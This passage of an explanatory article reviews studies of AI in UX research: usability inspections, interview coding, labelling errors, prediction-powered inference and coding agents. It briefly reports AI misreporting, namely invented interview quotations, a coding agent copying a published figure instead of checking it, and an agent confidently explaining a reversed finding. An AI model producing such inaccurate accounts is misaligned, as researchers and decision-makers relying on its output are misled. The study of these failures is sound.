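Identifying problems in a usability test takes judgement. Reeves (2018), in *How UX Practitioners Produce Findings in Usability Testing*, studied tests run by a design consultancy. During each session, observers decided together what counted as a problem, and they dropped some candidates. Any list of "real" problems that researchers use as a reference standard therefore depends partly on who compiled it.

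Because evaluators notice different things, teams use several. Suppose each evaluator has a probability *p* of finding any given problem, and one evaluator's success doesn't affect another's. The chance that all *n* evaluators miss the problem is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the share of problems that the group finds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.3, one evaluator finds 30% of the problems, two find 51%, three find 66% and five find 83%. The formula is only approximate because some problems are much easier to see than others, but it fits the human evaluators in the study by Zhong and colleagues fairly well. Individually, they found an average of 18% of the problems in one app and 17% in another. From these averages, the formula predicts that groups of five would find 63% and 61%, and they actually found 57% and 63%.

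### Five runs of one model are not five evaluators

The formula doesn't work for repeated runs of one model, because the runs aren't independent. Suppose the booking page has 100 problems and the model finds the same 70 every time. With *p* = 0.7, the formula predicts that five runs will find more than 99 problems, but they will find only 70. If the model can't tell that two screens use different words for the same thing, it will probably miss this on the fifth run too. Five people have different training and habits, so one often notices what another misses.

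Running the same model again may reveal few new problems. Zhong and colleagues reran their GPT-4 inspection over three months and from a second account, and the new runs repeated about 94% of the issues from the first. That consistency is useful to a team that wants to compare this month's design with last month's. Switching to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet revealed no genuine problems beyond those that GPT-4 or the human evaluators had already found.

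Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, measured consistency more strictly. They had GPT-4o check the source code of 30 websites against the ten heuristics, three times per site in separate sessions. Results from any two sessions matched in 82% to 85% of cases on whether a site had a problem under a given heuristic, but severity ratings matched in only 56% to 57%.

Some of the agreement in the first figure could be due to chance. GPT-4o reported a problem in more than four fifths of its checks, and two sessions that did so at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.5. Two sessions could also agree that a site broke a heuristic while describing different faults. Platt and colleagues point out that consistent results aren't necessarily correct, and they didn't compare the results with those of experts.

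### GPT-4 against freelancers and GPT-4o against specialists

Zhong and colleagues report the best result for AI. They took screenshots of a flat-hunting app and a language-learning app, covering four tasks in each, such as booking a viewing. GPT-4 inspected both apps, and a different group of five experienced freelancers inspected each one.

GPT-4 found 73% of the problems in the first app and 77% in the second, more than any individual freelancer or group of five freelancers. It was especially good at finding small layout faults, such as uneven spacing, and its performance stayed steady while the freelancers found fewer problems in later tasks. But the freelancers found 11 of the 13 problems that showed up only when comparing screens, while GPT-4 found six. They also found ten of the 14 catastrophic problems, one more than GPT-4.

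GPT-4 also raised 95 false alarms, compared with nine from the freelancers. About a third of its distinct reports were wrong. In one, it mistook the phone's own Wi-Fi symbol for a confusing part of the app. If each false alarm took ten minutes to dismiss, the hospital's developers would spend about two working days on all 95. The prompt probably contributed, because it required GPT-4 to identify at least two problems for every heuristic, even if the app had none.

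The reference standard also favours GPT-4, because it was compiled in a way that favours whoever contributes the most reports. The researchers merged GPT-4's findings with those of the freelancers and five research assistants, then removed whatever they judged not to be a problem. Every remaining problem that only GPT-4 had noticed therefore counted as one the freelancers had missed.

GPT-4o did much worse in a study that used a list of problems found only by people. Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, tested it on 20 screenshots of a Brazilian website with maps and data about mining. Three specialists had already found 66 problems on the site. GPT-4o found 14 of them (21%), and some matches are loose. For example, the researchers paired its complaint about a dense side menu with the specialists' complaint that the regional filters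 made no sense.

GPT-4o made 111 reports, of which 43 were duplicates. Of the 68 distinct reports, 27 were false alarms and 27 were genuine problems that the specialists hadn't listed. In nine of the false alarms, GPT-4o reported something that a still picture can't show, such as a missing response to a click. When the researchers tried the website, the response was there.

The two studies' results are closer than they look from the figures of 73% and 21%. If Guerino and colleagues had merged the lists as Zhong and colleagues did, GPT-4o would have found 41 of 93 problems (44%) and the specialists 71%. There is still a real difference, because GPT-4o found only 21% of the specialists' problems, while GPT-4 must have found at least half of the freelancers' problems in each app, given the totals that Zhong and colleagues report. A website for mining data is also less familiar than a language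 app, and the specialists had evaluated the site itself, while GPT-4o had only pictures of it.

For the hospital, the second study is probably the better guide to what AI will miss, because a booking system has special rules and many steps. Both studies support adding AI to a human inspection, since AI found real problems that people had overlooked.

### Which problem to fix first

A team that can make only three fixes needs to know which problems are most severe. Guerino and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the specialists gave the same severity rating to only six of the 14 problems that both identified. Their ratings did not differ significantly overall, but that comparison doesn't measure agreement on individual problems. For example, the specialists rated a problem with the filters as a catastrophe, while GPT-4o rated the corresponding problem as minor.

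Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation*, had six models rate the severity of usability problems on a learning website. Two usability experts had each tried a set of tasks on the site, 15 in total, and taken the screenshots given to the models. The models' ratings for each task differed from the experts' by an average of 0.83 severity levels. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was closest, at 0.40, and GPT-4.1 nano was furthest off, at 1.60.

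The models were poor at picking the tasks with the worst problems. When they used Nielsen's heuristics, five of the six put neither of the first expert's two most critical tasks in their own top two. Much of the better agreement that the researchers report for longer lists is due to the small number of tasks. The second expert had only six tasks, so any two lists of five must share at least four, and every model's list shared exactly four with the expert's. The first expert had nine tasks, so two random lists of five would share 2.8 on average, and the models' lists shared two or three with the expert's.

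The models ranked the first expert's tasks better when they used a cognitive walkthrough, in which the evaluator goes through a task and asks whether a user would manage each step. Three or four of their top five tasks were then also in the expert's top five. But on average, they agreed with the experts only 51% of the time on whether a task passed or failed. A team could use such rankings to group problems, but it should decide for itself what to fix first.

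### Recordings of real users

Software that flags moments in test recordings is older than today's language models. *uxSense* (Batch, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that extracts speech rate, pitch, posture and facial expression from a video and shows them as parallel timelines. People tend to talk more slowly when they run into a problem, so a researcher can jump to the slow passages instead of watching the whole recording. Five professionals tried the system and generally thought such tools could make their work easier, though one wanted to know how accurate the models were before trusting them. The system only points to passages worth watching, so the researcher still has to work out what went wrong.

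Newer models can take a video as input and write the findings themselves. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash screen recordings from 16 websites where customers design their own product, such as a guitar or a bicycle. The model took about four minutes per website and reported 148 problems in total. Six reviewers with software engineering experience checked the problems, with three reviewers assigned to each, and at least two of the three accepted 88.5% of them.

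This false-alarm rate is much lower than in the two earlier studies, but the reviewers read the AI's claim before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. All three reviewers gave the same verdict on only 54% of the problems. The study didn't measure how many problems the model missed. One of the researchers had made the recordings to demonstrate the websites, so they don't show customers getting lost.

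The most useful test for a design team used real sessions and a fairly recent model, ChatGPT 5.2. Lohri (2026), in *Mensch und Künstliche Intelligenz im User Experience Research*, a master's thesis written with a small Swiss agency, took 11 tests in which people tried a job application form on a phone while thinking aloud. Two experts had already listed the problems from the videos. ChatGPT received only transcripts, in three versions:

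| Transcript | Experts' problems found | ChatGPT's reports that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the transcription software | 52% | 51% |
| Corrected by a person | 63% | 65% |
| Corrected, with notes on what happened on screen | 67% | 68% |

To get the best result, a person had to spend about an hour correcting and annotating the transcript of each 30-to-45-minute session. ChatGPT took about ten minutes per test. Many participants spoke Swiss German, which the transcription software handled badly, so a team working in English might need less time for corrections. It would still have to add what happened on screen to the transcripts or use a model that can process the video.

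Some false alarms came from the test situation. ChatGPT reported audio trouble as a fault in the form, and repeatedly treated remarks such as "I would click here" as problems. In the best version, it reported 32 problems that the experts hadn't listed, but half of these were plausible on a closer look. For example, one participant couldn't select "until today" as the end date of a job. Lohri also had ChatGPT rate severity, but the ratings changed between transcript versions and Lohri judged them unusable.

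With the best transcripts, 51% of the problems reported by either the AI or people were reported by both. That falls within MeasuringU's range for pairs of human evaluators, but human evaluators often disagree with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

| Study and model | Problems missed | Distinct reports that were false alarms | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 | 27% and 23% of a merged list | 34% | Rated by the researchers |
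| Guerino and colleagues, GPT-4o | 79% of the specialists' list | 40% | Same rating for 6 of 14 shared problems |
| Lubos and colleagues (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not measured | 11.5% | Not compared with experts |
| Lohri, ChatGPT 5.2 with the best transcripts | 33% of the experts' list | 16% to 32% | Unusable |

The lower false-alarm figure for ChatGPT counts the plausible extra reports as genuine.

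OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and larger tests are appearing. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) introduces a set of 2,000 samples for testing how well models diagnose design faults, and *UXBench* (2026) is about whether AI critiques are specific enough to act on. Models that read images better will probably make fewer mistakes like the one about the Wi-Fi symbol, but a screenshot still won't show them what happens after a click.

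### What an inspection leaves out

In a usability inspection, an evaluator, whether a person or an AI model, predicts where users will have trouble without observing real users. Some of the predicted problems will never bother anyone. The evaluator might notice that the label "Manage booking" is vague, but can't know whether 2% or 40% of patients will misread it.

An inspector also works from the screens and tasks that the team supplies. Suppose patients open the booking page with their appointment letter in hand, and the letter shows the phone number in large type. Many will ring, however clear the page is. Because the letter isn't in the screenshots, neither an expert nor a model would find the cause by checking them against ten heuristics, and simulating clicks on the page wouldn't reveal it either.

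A test with real patients could show this if the researcher lets them bring the letter. But participants asked to cancel an appointment online will usually try, while at home they might give up after a minute or never open the page. To find out how often that happens, the hospital has to look at what patients do after the launch.

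## Coding interviews and drawing out themes

Somebody has to read the hospital team's twelve interview transcripts, decide what each passage is about and identify the themes they share. The team can check a problem found in a usability test by watching another patient to see whether it recurs, but it has no such check on what patients meant in an interview.

### Coding one passage

Suppose the interviewer asks a patient what she does about appointments she can't make, and she says:

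> "They'd put me down for the Tuesday and I can't do Tuesdays, my son's only at nursery till twelve. So I rang. Three times I rang. My sister said do it on the website, but then you go to the back of the queue, don't you? So I just left it. They were ever so nice about it last time, to be fair."

The team may already have a codebook with the codes "clash with work or family", "phone line busy", "website hard to use" and "forgot". Using a ready-made codebook is called deductive coding. The nursery is clearly a clash with family. "Phone line busy" probably fits the three calls, although she may have got through to a clerk who couldn't help. She never says the website is hard to use, though a coder might apply that code because she knew about the website and didn't use it. She thinks she would lose her place if she used it.

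The codebook has no code for that belief, so the team adds "expects to lose place in queue". Creating codes from the material is called inductive coding. The managers suspected the calendar page, so they probably would not have listed this code in advance. A team that used only the listed codes might well have counted her comment as another complaint about the website.

Suppose two other patients say they keep appointments they doubt they can attend, "just in case". Together with the new code, their remarks could support a theme such as "patients hold on to a slot because giving it up feels risky". This theme is a claim that other interviews could contradict. "Problems with rebooking" would be only a topic, which almost any set of interviews about appointments would produce and which wouldn't help a designer decide what to change.

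The patient's last sentence needs more interpretation. Researchers distinguish semantic codes, for what people say openly, from latent codes, for what they imply. "Last time" implies that she has missed an appointment before. She may be embarrassed about it and worried that the clinic will lose patience, or she may have learned that missing one has no consequences, and the transcript doesn't show which. A message about what missed appointments cost the hospital might work in the second case but frighten her away in the first.

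### When agreement between coders matters

Some teams treat coding as measurement. Two people code the same transcripts separately, calculate their agreement, discuss the differences and tighten the definitions. If the hospital wants to report that seven of twelve patients tried the phone first, the number shouldn't depend on who did the coding. These teams usually take disagreement as a sign of a fault in the codebook. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), raters placed 17.4% of quotations in more than one category, typically at boundaries that the codebook was already meant to define.

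Reflexive thematic analysis, from which Jowsey and colleagues want to exclude generative AI, doesn't aim for agreement between researchers. One researcher may hear embarrassment in "ever so nice" where another hears indifference. In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) contrast codebook thematic analysis, which keeps the codes stable so that a team can work consistently, with reflexive thematic analysis, which lets the codes change as the researcher's understanding does.

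Some readings are still better than others. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (Puranik, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the subjectivity that interpretation needs from bias, such as picking only the passages that fit what the researcher already believed. A researcher who hears embarrassment in the interviews still has to show the passages that support that reading and account for the patients who don't fit it.

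Design teams often mix the two approaches. At IBM, Candello and colleagues found some UX researchers sorting quotations into categories they had prepared, and others grouping them without a scheme.

### How AI gets from transcripts to themes

The quickest method is top-down. The researcher gives a model all the transcripts and asks for themes with supporting quotations. One risk is that the transcripts exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. Salgado and colleagues warn that the model may then drop part of the input without the user noticing. Twelve hour-long interviews come to roughly 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is well within the limit of some models but several times the limit of others.

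A bottom-up system codes the interviews passage by passage, then builds themes from the codes. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) show this with GPT-4 and interviews about how software engineers learn interpersonal skills. They first read and sorted the excerpts themselves. In their prompt, they then explained the study, the data, the task and what makes a good code, and asked for a table of quotations, codes and justifications. For the remark "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine", GPT-4 produced the codes "Recognition of false empathy" and "Observation of inauthentic managerial behavior".

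The researchers merged duplicate codes, reworded vague ones and threw out those that oversimplified. GPT-4 grouped the remaining codes into themes, including "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models". The researchers then checked whether the codes in each theme shared a meaning or only looked alike.

Other systems leave the grouping to a separate program. It converts each code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that codes with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups codes with similar embeddings, and a language model names each group. In the hospital's case, this method might group "phone line busy" with "prefers to phone", although one is an obstacle and the other a habit. It might also separate "just left it" from "kept it just in case", although both belong to the theme about holding on to a slot.

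### Where the output goes wrong

Invented quotations are the easiest failure to catch. One designer at IBM said that AI had returned quotes that "were just wrong". In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025), early versions of the prompt produced passages that weren't in the interviews. A program can detect invented quotations by searching the transcript for the exact words, and DeTAILS discards any it can't find.

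A real quotation can still be poor evidence for its code. One researcher who tried DeTAILS accepted a code but thought the quotation beside it didn't match. A text search would confirm that the patient said "do it on the website", but not that those words support the code "website hard to use".

AI also produces labels that name only the topic of an answer, not what the person said about it. In one of the interviews that Martinez Montes's team used, an engineer was asked how the company promotes diversity and replied, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and another "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The first label would fit any answer to the question. People write such labels too, and the study's evaluators criticised some of the human labels as too broad.

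AI-generated themes can cover too much or overlap. Reviewers at IBM wanted some of the AI's groups split in two, while Martinez Montes's evaluators wanted two AI themes merged.

Clustering can make minority views disappear. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in IBM's system, forms groups where many codes lie close together and treats isolated codes as noise. If only one patient mentions that she can't read the hospital's letters, the code for her comment may end up in no group. A DeTAILS user noticed a similar risk with recent posts, which might be too few to show up as a theme. Several people interviewed at IBM wanted to see the outliers, and one thought all the signals were in the edge cases. Some product managers were happy with a short list of main topics, where outliers are least likely to appear.

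### Blind ratings of AI codes and themes

Martinez Montes and colleagues tested AI on 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being that two researchers had already coded by hand. They used o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at different stages. Four experts compared human and AI codes for 24 passages without knowing which were which. The experts are co-authors of the paper but had no part in designing the study or writing the prompts. They preferred the AI codes in 58 of 95 judgements (61%).

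One expert, who chose the AI codes 20 times out of 23, accounts for most of that lead. The other three chose them in 38 of 72 judgements (53%), and one of those three preferred the human codes overall. The researchers also suspect that the AI codes benefited from being concise and consistent. The human codes were often longer and sometimes redundant, even where they stayed closer to what the engineer meant.

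The experts then scored another 24 sets of AI codes from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), using a rubric based on Braun and Clarke's quality criteria. The AI did best at explaining why it had chosen a passage (3.21) and staying relevant to the research question (3.04), and worst at balancing stated and implied meaning (2.59).

The prompt instructed the models to code semantically, so a low score for implied meaning is probably due in part to that instruction. It also included the rubric's description of excellent work for the models to check their output against, which may have raised the other scores. The experts warned that a persuasive explanation could hide a weak code. In the hospital project, a model could produce a persuasive explanation of why "website hard to use" matters to this patient, and a busy reader might not go back to the interview to see that she never said so.

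To find themes, the researchers ran five combinations of models on all 15 interviews and picked the most promising result, a set of nine themes. Three of the experts rated the set. "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary" got a median of 3 or 4 on every criterion. "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership" got 1 for both its central idea and the clarity of its boundaries, and the experts suggested merging it into another theme. They didn't rate any themes developed by people on the same scale, so we can't tell from the scores whether people would have done better.

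Braun and Clarke's method has six phases: getting to know the data, coding, generating themes, reviewing them, defining and naming them, and writing up. Martinez Montes's team proposes that people lead the first and last phases and that AI assists with the middle four, with experts checking the output before each new step. The team adopted this division from the start and didn't test it against any other.

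Experience at the design agency Stby supports reading the data first. Barnard and colleagues report that researchers could check the AI's themes only when they knew the interviews themselves, and that this was harder for someone who had done only part of the fieldwork. On several projects, one person worked alone with the AI on an analysis that the whole team would once have done. Some found this isolating, and the team concluded that the AI's wider range of themes couldn't replace a good conversation between colleagues.

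### What researchers change and what they leave alone

DeTAILS lets the researcher correct the AI at every step. The researcher supplies research questions and background papers, and the system suggests relevant concepts. It then codes a sample of the data. The researcher edits the resulting codebook, and the system applies it to the rest of the data. Finally, the system groups the codes and proposes themes, which the researcher can rename, merge or rearrange.

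Sharma and colleagues had 18 qualitative researchers, from novices to people with over ten years' experience, each analyse 30 Reddit discussions with an AI tool that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharma's team measured how much of the AI's output survived the participants' editing, using the F1 score, which is 1 when nothing changes. The average was 0.86 for the first suggested concepts, 0.90 for the initial codes, 0.97 for the codes applied to the remaining data and 1.00 for the themes.

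By this measure, none of the 18 participants changed the themes. The themes may have been excellent, but people who were tired or had come to trust the system would have produced the same perfect score. Theme building is the most interpretive step, and participants reached it at the end of the analysis, with the AI's answer already on the screen. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that statistical alignment isn't the same as adequate interpretation, and participants found some quotations less nuanced than they would have liked despite the high scores.

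The analysis took about 33 minutes. The researchers compare this with the seven to eight hours that manual analysis typically takes, but nobody in the study did the work manually. One participant said she would probably spend a week checking the output before using it in a real study, which would cancel out the time saved. The participants also questioned the AI's suggestions much more than their own assumptions, so Sharma's team concluded that the system suits codebook analysis better than reflexive analysis. The team analysed its own interviews with the participants by hand.

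In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) recorded the edits three experienced researchers made as they analysed interviews about teacher training in Ghana with a customised GPT. The team had developed the tool using GPT-4 Turbo. All three researchers reworded, deleted, rejected and added codes. When the AI explained a lecturer's complaint in terms of "time and effort", one researcher told it to mention emotional labour and professional strain. The same researcher rejected a near-quotation and insisted on the speaker's exact words.

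The researchers' backgrounds affected how they interpreted the interviews. One had been a teaching assistant and linked that experience to how they read remarks about intellectual stimulation at universities. But each researcher worked on an assigned transcript, so some of the differences in what they accepted or rejected may come from the interviews rather than the researchers.

### Trust and a test at IBM

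Candello and colleagues interviewed 21 people at one company, across six countries. Twelve were UX researchers, four were designers and five were product managers. Those who distrusted AI's insights complained of invented or misattributed quotations, missing content, answers that changed between attempts, and conclusions they couldn't trace back to the transcript. They were happier using AI to polish reports or restructure data. Many tried to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's.

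One researcher said that the AI's findings would sound great to someone who didn't know the product, but "it's just fluff". That contrast between sounding good and being right helps explain why product managers were more optimistic. Only two of the five product managers talked about thematic analysis, and only when asked. One said the term was new and the other found it confusing. The product managers mostly needed short conclusions to pass on to sales teams and customers, and a fluent summary meets that need whether or not it is right. However, one product manager also said that AI shouldn't derive insights without people involved. All five worked at one company, so we can't tell from their answers how common the optimism is.

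Most of the researchers had been working top-down, so Candello's team tested whether a bottom-up system would do better. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted topics related to the research objectives from two of the interviews, statement by statement. HDBSCAN clustered the topics, and Llama named and summarised each cluster. Four UX researchers from the team each rated the AI's analysis of one interview and analysed the other by hand.

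The raters called almost 80% of the topics a good or great match for the statement. They gave lower ratings for whether topics belonged in their clusters, and lower still for the cluster names and summaries, so the system did worse as it moved from the text towards themes.

Candello and colleagues also compared the topics from pairs of analysts using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of topics that both analysts assigned by the number that either assigned. If one analyst gives the hospital patient "clash with work or family" and "phone line busy", and another gives "clash with work or family" and "expects to lose place in queue", they share one topic out of three and score 0.33. At IBM, two people averaged 0.51, and a person and the AI averaged 0.41. The difference is statistically significant but tentative, because it is based on two interviews and Llama itself judged which topics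 were similar.

The AI assigned topics to 12 statements that a human analyst had left without any. One interview had 21 of these extra topics, of which one rater accepted eight and the other 16. The other interview had ten, of which one rater accepted two and the other six. Unlike the researchers in Nyaaba's study, these raters judged the same output, so the differences came from the raters. If IBM had used only one rater per interview, the extra topics could have looked mostly useful or mostly wrong, depending on the rater.

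Puranik and colleagues interviewed 16 qualitative researchers, five of them in industry. The researchers still preferred coding without AI, but they were open to AI suggestions they could accept or reject. Many were uncomfortable with coding first and having AI check the result, because it undermined their sense of owning the analysis. Yet, unlike starting with AI suggestions, this order lets the researcher read the interview before seeing the AI's interpretation.

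### What a match with human codes proves

Studies often treat agreement with human coders as proof that AI can code interviews. This is reasonable for a factual code, such as whether a patient tried to phone. If a person and a model independently reach the same answer, it is probably right, although both can make the same mistake, for example by assuming that the line was busy all three times she called.

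*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agreement between coders tracks the quality of their coding. Three trained people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system, using a codebook of 72 codes. The human coders' average Jaccard score was 0.52 with each other and 0.30 with the models. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 0.34 and the oldest, GPT-4o, reached 0.23, so all five failed by the usual standard of agreement with human coders.

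An education researcher with teaching experience then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 555 pairs with one human set and one AI set, the researcher preferred the human codes 51.5% of the time and the AI codes 48.5%. A ranking based on all 855 comparisons put two of the models above two of the three people.

The expert's choices weren't random, although random choices would also have produced an even split. For several codes, the human coders agreed with each other, but the expert consistently sided with the AI. For others, people and models agreed moderately well, but the expert endorsed neither, so in both cases agreement had hidden a shared error.

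The human coders had also settled borderline cases together over three rounds of training, while the models got only the written codebook and definitions. Some of the gap between 0.52 and 0.30 may therefore reflect how well the three people had learned to think alike. The study's main weakness is that it relies on a single expert, whose judgement is one more interpretation and could also be biased.

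If a passage has no single right reading, a match between the AI's code and a researcher's shows only that both interpreted it the same way. For example, two researchers and a model might all code "they were ever so nice about it last time" as "satisfied with staff", and all miss the patient's hint that this has happened before. A mismatch doesn't show who is wrong either, since the one coder who disagrees may be the only one who noticed the hint. Errors like these also carry over into any statistics based on counts of the codes.

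A match between human and AI codes means even less if the person saw the AI's codes first. Puranik and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI suggestions increased agreement among human coders but risked "shallow agreement", because they converged on the suggestions instead of interpreting the text for themselves. The high F1 scores for DeTAILS measure agreement of this kind.

Having several models discuss the codes doesn't fully solve the problem. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) warns that models with similar designs and training data can agree too readily and reinforce each other's biases. Liu's team cites a study of more than 77,000 coding decisions in which single models matched or outperformed groups of models. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) argues that because AI and human codes often differ, several coders should review the work, as human teams already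 do.

To test whether patients hold on to appointments because they fear losing their place, the hospital could promise on the booking page and in the letter that anyone who rebooks will keep their place. If no more patients rebook than before, the theme was probably wrong or incomplete, even if every coder agreed on it.

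## Statistical analysis by AI

A hospital may want to test two versions of its booking page to see which draws fewer complaints. AI can label thousands of patients' comments so that the team can count the complaints, and it can run the statistics. Errors in the labels can make the two versions appear to differ when they don't. An AI system that chooses its own analysis may reach a different conclusion each time it runs, or the one its user hoped for.

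### How labelling errors create a difference

Suppose designs A and B each get 1,000 comments, 20% of which are complaints, so there is no difference to find. The AI catches 90% of the complaints about each design. But it wrongly flags as complaints 5% of the other comments on design A and 10% of those on design B, perhaps because people who saw design B often mention the trouble they had with the old page.

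| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints the AI catches (of 200) | 180 | 180 |
| Other comments it wrongly flags (of 800) | 40 | 80 |
| Complaint rate it reports | 22% | 26% |
| Share of its labels that are correct | 94% | 90% |

The team tests the four-point difference by dividing it by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from sample to sample. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the result, called z, is about 2.1. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the team would wrongly conclude that design B draws more complaints.

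The test accounts for random variation in which patients left a comment, but it assumes that every label is correct. More data makes the problem worse. With 10,000 comments per design and the same error rates, z would be 6.6.

If the true complaint rate is *p*, and the AI catches a share *s* of complaints and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, it reports a rate of:

*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

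If an AI detects a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, and both rates are the same for two designs, the measured difference between the designs is (*s* − *f*) times the real one. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a real gap of 4 percentage points is measured as 3.4, and the team may miss it. When the error rates differ between designs, they can create a false gap, or hide or reverse a real one.

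### Correcting the result with hand labels

To correct the estimate, the team randomly samples another 200 comments per design. The AI labels them, and so do people who can't see the AI's labels. The team then adds the average difference between the labels (human minus AI) to the AI's figure for the original 1,000 comments.

On average, the AI will miss four complaints among the 200 comments on design A and wrongly flag eight other comments, so the complaint rate it reports will be two points too high. For design B, it will miss four and wrongly flag 16, making the rate six points too high. Correcting for these errors gives 22 − 2 = 20% for design A and 26 − 6 = 20% for design B, which removes the false difference between them.

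That is the expected result, and any one sample of 200 will be somewhat off. For each design, the squared standard error is:

*r*(1 − *r*)/1,000 + *v*/200

Here *r* is the complaint rate the AI reports and *v* is the variance of the gap between human and AI labels (0.060 for A and 0.096 for B). Adding the variances for the two designs and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3.4 points for the difference. Using only the 400 hand labels would give a standard error of 4.0 points. The AI's 2,000 labels therefore improve precision about as much as hand-labelling another 80 comments per design, which is a modest gain.

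In this example, the simple correction is less precise than the hand labels alone once the AI mislabels more than about one comment in eight. Pooling the AI and hand labels without a correction would leave a false gap of about 3.3 points.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes it alongside a related method, design-based supervised learning, which also handles samples where some comments were more likely to be selected than others. It adds that the correction can work better if the team keeps the model's probability for each label instead of only the most likely label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) names a software package for each method, ppi_py for Python and dsl for R, so a team doesn't have to program the corrections itself.

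### The "LLM hacking" study

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI labels lead to a wrong conclusion. The title refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In LLM hacking, the choice of model or prompt changes the labels, which can change the conclusion.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models, including GPT-4o, label the texts using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from the AI labels with the result from the original reference labels, which were mostly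 made by people.

At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of null hypotheses, here meaning comparisons in which the reference labels showed no significant difference. Where there was a true difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures show how often a researcher could get a false result on purpose by choosing among at least 90 combinations, some of which used very small models. With only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false positive for 69.7% of null hypotheses.

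Honest researchers who pick one reasonable model and prompt have a lower but still high risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. The average of the error rates for null hypotheses and for true differences was about 31% with the best models and 50% with the smallest. GPT-4o missed 32% of the true differences and found a false one in 26% of the null comparisons.

Good labelling didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, a combination scored 0.96 out of 1 for labelling but gave the wrong conclusion for 16% of the hypotheses. The risk of a wrong conclusion also didn't depend on how well the human labellers agreed with each other. Errors were most common for results near the significance threshold, like the z of 2.1 in the booking example.

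Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. False positives fell to around 10% with 100 human labels and no AI labels, compared with 30% to 38% with AI labels alone or an uncorrected mix. The statistical corrections at best cut false positives to about the intended 5%, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more true differences than the uncorrected mix. Using 1,000 human labels and no AI labels gave the lowest overall risk of any method, about 20%.

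This seems to conflict with the booking example, where the AI labels helped a little. The results probably differ because the AI in the example mislabels only 6% to 10% of comments, while models did much worse on many of the 37 tasks. Poor labels add little information even after correction.

The models are now old, and newer ones probably mislabel less. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, and a hospital can't remove its ambiguous comments so easily. About half the hypotheses were somewhat artificial, because they compared texts with and without a certain keyword. The 31% is therefore a rough guide to the size of the problem. A team can get a better figure for its own comments by labelling 200 of them by hand.

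### AI agents that run the analysis

A coding agent is an AI system that writes analysis code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to do next. Agents can already do well when someone else has chosen the analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents could reproduce 221 results from 54 papers, given the papers' data and code. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%, partly because it often couldn't get the old code to run.

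Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's success on these tasks fell to 63% because it tended to copy the number from the paper. Agents are therefore poor at independently checking results they have already been given.

Agents make more mistakes when they have to turn a plan into code. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on patient data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and compared its results with a published analysis. In each of six runs where the AI wrote its own plan, its code left out the same 184 cases because they fell exactly on a cut-off. The same error would occur if the hospital team wanted patients with three or more missed appointments and the code selected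 only those with more than three.

The quality of the plan didn't predict the quality of the code. One of the two best plans excluded a variable from the model, but the code included it. Another run got the direction of a finding backwards and then explained it confidently. In nearly every run, the numbers in the written summary matched the code's output, so a reviewer who compared only those two would have found nothing wrong.

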